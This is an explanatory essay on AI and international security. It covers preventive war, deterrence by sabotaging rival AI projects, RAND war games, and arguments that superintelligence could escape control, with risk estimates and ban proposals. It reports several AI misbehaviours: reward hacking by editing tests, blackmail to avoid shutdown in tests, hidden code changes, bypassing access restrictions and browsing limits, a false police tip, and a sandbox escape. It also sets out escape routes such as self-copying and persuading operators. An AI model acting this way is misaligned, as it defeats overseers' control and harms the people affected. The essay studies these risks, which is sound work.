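In the first case, both states could do better than war. If the rising state handed over 0.4 of the good every year forever, the declining state would receive 4, as much as it expects from attacking, and both would avoid the losses of a war. But next year the declining state's chance of winning will be only 0.2. Fighting would then gain it nothing, so the rising state could stop handing over the share without fear of attack.

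In the second case the chance falls only to 0.55, and a generous offer this year makes up for the loss. The speed of the change matters more than its eventual size. If the chance fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, the declining state would wait at every step, even though it would end up as weak as in the first case. With a cost of 7, it never attacks, however far its chances are about to fall, because it would expect to lose more from a war than it gained.

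The example assumes that the shift in power is permanent and that the rival will later concede only what the other state could win by war. A state would have less reason to attack if it expected to catch up again, or if its rival had other motives for restraint, such as trade. The example also assumes that both states know the odds exactly, which is unrealistic for AI. A government that overestimated a rival's progress could start a war to prevent a shift in power that would not have happened anyway.

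The example suggests that the risk of war over AI depends mainly on how suddenly the balance of power would change and how destructive a war would be. If AI systems could improve themselves fast enough to give one state an overwhelming lead within a year, the situation would resemble the first case. Nuclear weapons make the situation more like the third. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this point. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if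 a rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself in advance by instructing its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. If this worked, the restraint would no longer depend on the goodwill of future presidents. But China would have to be able to verify it, and Delaney thinks the United States might not want to restrict itself so tightly. A dominant United States might also leave China alone out of self-interest, since a confrontation would use up resources and sacrifice trade, but Chinese leaders may not want to stake their country's independence on that.

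*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for misjudgements, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, which is what makes attack attractive in the example.

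### Could both sides hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think rival states could both hold back, because they regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their made-up example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell, which is presumably what they meant.) A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0.

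With these numbers, a state should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough. But the result depends heavily on what a lone racer would gain. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival did. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side pursues its own advantage and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

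RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the single-round version of the game the two countries sabotage each other. The model can't show whether the real governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. People who expect the winner to be safe and dominant will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who expect war or loss of control will see a trust dilemma.

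Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a frightened government might reason. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build theirs despite the risk to everyone. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5%, the same leaders would hold back.

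Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty covering all AI. They are more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

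Some cooperation doesn't need inspections. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

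In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They have less faith in voluntary restraint. They argue that armed forces want the very abilities a treaty would forbid, so a promise to stop would mean little without a threat behind it. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait for it to succeed. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another from seizing dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

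A government watching a rival approach superintelligence has a reason to disable the project whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate to everyone else. The rival can foresee this, so it should expect to lose its investment and decide not to try. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable an AI project before it is finished, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to destroy cities after an attack.

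For this to work, each state must be able to see roughly what the other is building and must know that the other is willing to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy for now, because a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs consumer products. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

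Their ladder of escalation has five rungs:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with training data or a model's weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.
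3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Hackers delete code or disable the cooling systems and power plants that data centres depend on.
4. **Physical attacks.** Armed forces strike data centres or their power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities.** States attack many data centres or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They want governments to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to keep advanced chips from extremists and rogue regimes, who may not respond rationally to threats. They propose that states agree not to fortify their projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Fortification would be difficult anyway. They estimate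 that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the world and a policy. Their paper says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the idea, says only that the superpowers may soon be in that position. The researchers do not want the standoff to last for decades. They want it to give states time and a motive to develop inspections, after which AI could advance more safely.

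### Objections to MAIM

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which appeared a month after the MAIM paper, Delaney and Peter Wildeford list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks several of them. Someone writing as one of the MAIM paper's authors agreed in the comments that nuclear deterrence is much more stable but said the article overstated the difficulties.

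Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, because a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The reply in the comments proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The reply argues that a recursion would probably last months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

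This line is better than none, but it is less clear than it was in 2025 because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI. A rival would have to decide how much human involvement still counts. Delaney points out that a vague line can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, so it is probably more careful than it would be if it knew its jets were safe. A state could also make its limits known by starting with minor sabotage, but this works only if the other side recognizes the first attack as a warning.

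Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might move underground or divide training among many sites, which could keep rivals from finding the projects they want to sabotage. Even if a rival finds the buildings, it may misjudge what the AI inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The proponents answer that frontier AI still needs very concentrated computing power, and that states which value stability could agree to keep it concentrated. This is plausible as long as frontier AI needs such concentration, but it makes MAIM depend on the kind of agreement it was supposed to make less necessary.

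**Doubtful effects.** Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in a response to the paper that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney observe that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might also prevent the strike. In his essay "Refining MAIM", David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay among differing views on cyberattacks and consider it unclear whether such attacks would be enough.

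Delaney gives some reasons to think sabotage could still work. Rebuilding takes time, and a rival may catch up during it. China might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the US armed forces would then hesitate to trust those models in a war. In the comments, the defender of MAIM adds that stealing a model's weights is also a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

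Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that a government won't take a failed training run as a warning if it blames its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may never discover the attack. But to deter anyone, the attacker would have to reveal what it had done, which would bring back the danger of retaliation.

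The victim of sabotage might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation. China's threat of sabotage would then no longer be credible. This seems the most serious objection, though it applies mainly to open attacks on data centres and power stations. Countries already spy on one another and carry out cyberattacks without starting nuclear wars.

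Mazarr and his colleagues worried most about how MAIM would affect a tense relationship. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

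Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics, and Delaney took account of their reply in a more sympathetic assessment. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is. The first, that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, gets about 70%. The second, that China would then respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, gets about 60%. The third, that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, also gets about 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the plan would work. The estimates are guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is fairly likely.

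Delaney's estimates also imply a 17% chance of the worst outcome, in which China would attack and the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all of those cases would end in nuclear war, but that is a high risk for a scheme meant to keep the peace.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative is based on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A laboratory may come up with an idea quickly, but scientists still have to test it and factories have to make the product. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest, so preventive war would make little sense. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about the more likely dangers, which are separate incidents such as a terrorist's attempt to make a pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or an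 AI system that causes harm on its own.

Mazarr calls the proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would watch foreign AI programmes closely and improve its ability to trace attacks and detect AI systems that escape control.
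- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so that it never fell far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, strengthen its cybersecurity, and prepare power grids and emergency services to keep working during a disruption.

Resilience is the most important part. An attacker that cannot expect to disable its rival's AI, or to escape retaliation, has less reason to strike. In the preventive-war example, resilience lowers the attacker's chance of winning now and raises the losses it would suffer by trying. It also protects against accidents and terrorists, which threats of sabotage do not deter. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly seeks to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

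The promises of restraint are weaker. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and the commitment problem explains why. If China came to believe it was about to lose its independence, a past promise would not stop it from attacking. Parts of the plan also conflict. Hiding and dispersing data centres protects them from attack but makes it harder to reassure a rival about what they are used for, and a treaty on superintelligence would depend on being able to find them. Heavy investment to avoid falling behind may look to China like racing.

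Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree partly because they are preparing for different rates of AI progress. If AI improves gradually, resilience is clearly better, because MAIM creates a danger of war for little benefit. But resilience may not be enough to reassure a state that is falling behind if AI improves explosively. The incidents of 2026 so far, including an AI agent that escaped its sandbox at OpenAI and an "AI-enabled" cyberattack on a British ministry, look more like the separate dangers Mazarr predicted than like a grab for world power. They are little evidence of how fast AI will improve, but resilience would have been useful against them.

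### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises to study how officials might behave in such a crisis. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The players have to recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and played over two turns. Note-takers record which questions the players argue about and what they wish the government had prepared. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of simulations.

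The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times and describe in one of the *Infinite Potential* reports. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks for government support.

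The players had to judge whether to believe either claim, and their advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a faster and more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

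Predd and colleagues found that beliefs about an untested technology determined how much risk of conflict people would accept. This supports Mitre's warning that mistaken beliefs could cause instability. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead.

The participants were Americans advising an American president, so the exercises cannot show how China would react. Katzke and Futerman cite a separate war game, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who fell behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. That game comes closer to testing whether a country would start a preventive war, although its players faced none of the risks of a real one.

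A second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how an accident could become a confrontation. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times for another *Infinite Potential* report, with 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts taking part in all. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that are spreading around the world under nobody's control.

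Before they knew this, players in all four runs discussed whether China was to blame. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system out of control was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more inclined to act aggressively. They could agree on some measures for either case, such as isolating compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. But they thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against the AI. If they wrongly blamed China in the first week, they could lose the help they would need from it a week later.

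## The view that superintelligence would endanger every state

Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers expect a superintelligence to escape its makers' control, whoever they are, so the first country to build one would be in as much danger as its rivals. They therefore reject an assumption behind the case for winning an AI race, which is that the winner could control what it had built. In a July 2026 PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon for a country to wield.

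ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, has put this view into a short text for politicians to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, can "boost growth, innovation, and public services", but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Its signatories ask the UK to pass binding rules for the most powerful systems. In August 2026 the group counted more than 125 UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones as supporters, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. The UK total includes MPs, members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and peers, among them a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose.

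ControlAI's definition of superintelligence varies. On its main website, the term means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. In the German version of its *Campaign Statement*, it means systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under the German version, superintelligence is a security threat by definition, which leaves nothing to dispute. The substantive question is whether AI far more capable than humans would escape oversight.

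### Why a superintelligence might escape control

The argument begins with how AI systems get their goals, which programmers do not write into the model. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers score the model's attempts at a task, though the score is only a stand-in for what they want. The training process then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

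Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and gives it a point whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. Training might produce a model that aims at working software, at passing tests, or at whatever its examiner will approve. All three behave alike until the model gets a chance to edit the tests. More generally, Rendall and colleagues argue that developers reward what a system does while knowing little about why it does it. More testing may not reveal which aim a model has, because frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

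An experiment by Anthropic shows how training can go wrong. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that an experimental model trained on real programming tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that the model could cheat on and given it material about how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

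Findings like the last one give engineers some reason to think they can learn to shape an AI system's goals reliably. A more philosophical hope is that any sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and want to do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would arrive at the same moral truths, and that a system might recognise such truths without acting on them. The engineering hope seems better.

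More resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. Many researchers therefore expect very different AI systems to seek power and resist shutdown, which would make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. Such behavior requires neither malice nor consciousness. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose nest is flooded by an engineer who doesn't hate ants but wants to build a reservoir. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the neorealist theory of international relations, in which states seek power because it helps them survive, whatever else they may want.

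In 2025 tests, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and let it find emails suggesting it would be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, and that other companies' models showed similar patterns. The researchers had built the scenarios to leave the model few harmless ways of protecting itself, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often it would behave this way in everyday use. In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog noted substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also described newer cases in which models altered records, hid a change to some code or coached a human to act for them.

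It is still uncertain whether this behaviour would grow into a bid for power over people in general. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain little from taking over a country, and trying to would probably make it miss the deadline. Developers can also train models to accept correction, and if the training works, accepting correction becomes part of the model's goal. In a 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues cite, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

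An off switch protects people only if they know when to use it and the system cannot stop them. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, talk its operators into leaving it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They quote a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its code and engineering instructions to a foreign government with little to lose and promises to help that government dominate the world. Rivalry between states would then help the AI escape, since one government might shelter a system that another was trying to shut down.

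People who doubt this part of the argument expect that, if abilities grow gradually, clumsy escape attempts would come before competent ones and give developers warnings they could learn from. An escaped copy of a very large model would also need many specialised chips, whose owners could cut it off once they noticed.

The leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, are less sure that warnings would come in time. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) describes a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had them publish on 30 November 2026. Its two signatories, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which leaves open whether the techniques will work. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's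 ability to oversee them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way.

The objection that a race favours developers who neglect safety applies to companies in the same city as much as to rival states. Even if every developer is careful, having more of them creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose a planned system is dangerous, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance that somebody builds it is 5%. With ten who judge independently, it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with twenty it is about 64%.

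Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. The calculation overstates the problem because real developers use similar methods and read one another's results, so their errors overlap. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of those programmes could pay for a frontier model today.

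Competition can also reward safety, because customers will not keep paying for an agent that wrecks their files. But customers punish only the faults they notice, so they would have no reason to avoid a model whose dangerous tendencies appeared only in a far more capable successor.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked another company without being told to. The same month, Anthropic began publishing reports on incidents involving its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic released on 9 October 2026, describes the mildest cases.

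Anthropic describes four kinds of behaviour. Its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal.

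Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam, but two months passed before anyone detected and reported what the model had done, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the tip, because the plan to catch and correct misbehaviour early depends on people noticing it.

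These cases support the claim that training does not reliably give a model the aims its makers intended, since Claude treated rules as obstacles to finishing a task. The cases are much weaker evidence that AI will seek power, because the model wasn't collecting resources for its own purposes. In September, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the more serious cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and said the models kept working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it also published findings that reflected badly on it.

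### Expert estimates of the risk

In 2023, many leading AI researchers and several company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that experts take the concern seriously, but signing did not require them to say how likely they thought extinction was.

In the largest survey, conducted that same year, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% of the researchers thought power-seeking AI at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Most of the researchers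 invited did not reply, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The answers are also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took a different approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and estimated each step of the argument separately, assuming that the earlier steps had come true:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
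| --- | --- |
| Advanced AI agents that plan strategically are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

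Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Doubling a single estimate, such as the 40% for the difficulty of building safe versions, would double the result, so two people who disagree about one engineering question can reach very different results.

Insiders have recently given higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. That month Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence and called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Both were speaking personally, and people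 who volunteer such statements are not a representative sample of insiders.

Nobody can check these numbers, because extinction leaves no track record to score forecasts against. They do show that many people in the field are seriously concerned, though few are nearly certain of disaster. Even a 5% chance would be an extraordinary risk for a government to accept on its citizens' behalf.

### Objections and replies

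The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself into superintelligence. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. Rendall and colleagues disagree with Thorstad but rank the paper among the strongest sceptical work.

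How far self-improvement could raise an AI system's ability depends on how the gain changes from round to round. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. If each round instead adds 10% more than the one before, the gain is about 159 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. De Zoete and Burnikell report evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of new models. That evidence fits either case, because even a process with shrinking gains brings improvements at first. AI research agents remove the shortage of human researchers, but experiments still need chips and time.

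If Thorstad is right, developers and governments will have longer to test each generation of AI and learn from its failures. But a superintelligent system might be just as hard to control even if it took thirty years to develop. His argument therefore suggests that a sudden loss of control is less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

James Fearon, the political scientist who analysed preventive war as a commitment problem, raises a more basic doubt by asking how anyone can "constructively define" something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real. Nobody before modern medicine could have described a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be possible. One can also define an ability by its results. A chess player can recognise a program that beats every human without being able to predict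 its moves. Fearon's question is harder for legislators, who must specify in advance exactly what is illegal.

Makers of current models judge them low-risk. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The assessment did not cover deliberate misuse by humans. Hubinger also considered the models of September 2026 low-risk, but gave the estimate of more than 10% for the coming decade.

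A reassuring judgement about today's models is consistent with fear of superintelligence, which is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Even for today's models, the judgement is reassuring only if those that can recognise a test have not misled the testers. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success will make companies and governments complacent. They see the same mistake in nuclear policy, where decades without a nuclear war have persuaded many people that deterrence will work forever.

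### Bans, treaties and pacing

Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined to back the bill. Sobel admits that the bill alone might not produce an international agreement, and without one a British ban would not affect most of the world's frontier developers. ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence anywhere, and the Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for a "trust but verify" system to enforce this.

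On 23 September, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their proposal would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares the maximum penalty, 20 years in prison, to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

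Their definition of superintelligence runs into Fearon's difficulty. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The first half of the definition does look too loose, since a court would have to decide which abilities count. The second half is closer to what the sponsors fear, but hard to test for safely.

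The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley, would first make a halt possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, monitor their use, and plan for emergencies. The institute's researchers then want a Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field could justify confidence in continuing. They think this could take decades.

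Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives: a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. In their ratings, they use "lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
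| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the low ones for a Halt assume that governments agree to it and enforce it. Barnett and Scher concede that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. If one country refused to join, the others would have to tolerate its project or threaten it, which would bring back the danger of war.

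Others want international rules without a ban. After warnings from AI researchers in September 2026, the former British minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham proposes four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and governments should keep AI away from people who would misuse it. Self reports that Burnham hopes to turn these into a G20 compact. The guardrails would let companies pursue superintelligence as long as they could show that humans remained in control.

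In September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies endorsed slowing AI development without stopping it, which intensified the debate over doomsday scenarios, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Amodei expanded on the idea in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

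The effect of such a wait depends on how fast new models arrive. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, adding three months to each would reduce its output over three years from six generations to four. Testers would gain useful time, but the company would still reach the sixth generation eighteen months later. Barnett and Scher expect the control problem to take far longer than that to solve, so for them a 90-day wait between generations would only delay the same mistake and would not be a milder form of a Halt.

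The burden of proof also differs. A Halt would require developers to show that continuing was safe, while Amodei's plan would let them continue unless an evaluator found a reason to stop them. If clear signs of danger appear only after a sharp acceleration has begun, as de Zoete and Burnikell fear, an evaluator might see them too late. But if the dangers appear early and engineers can fix them, a moratorium lasting decades would deprive people of medical treatments and other benefits for little gain in safety.

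Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, which Cappelletti notes has put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. For now, the companies would have to set their own pace. But the two camps could work together on the first steps. To enforce a 90-day wait, a government would need inspectors, knowledge of where the largest computing clusters are and the legal power to stop a training run. These are also most of what Barnett and Scher want from an Off Switch.

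## The view that AI's effect on security will be gradual and manageable

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They also think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that a laboratory breakthrough can change the balance of power within months, which is an assumption behind plans to win an AI race or to sabotage a rival's project in time.

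"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper describes AI as a tool that people and institutions shape, and objects to treating it as a separate species that will decide its own future. It presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so it does not rule out faster change.

### Invention, products and adoption

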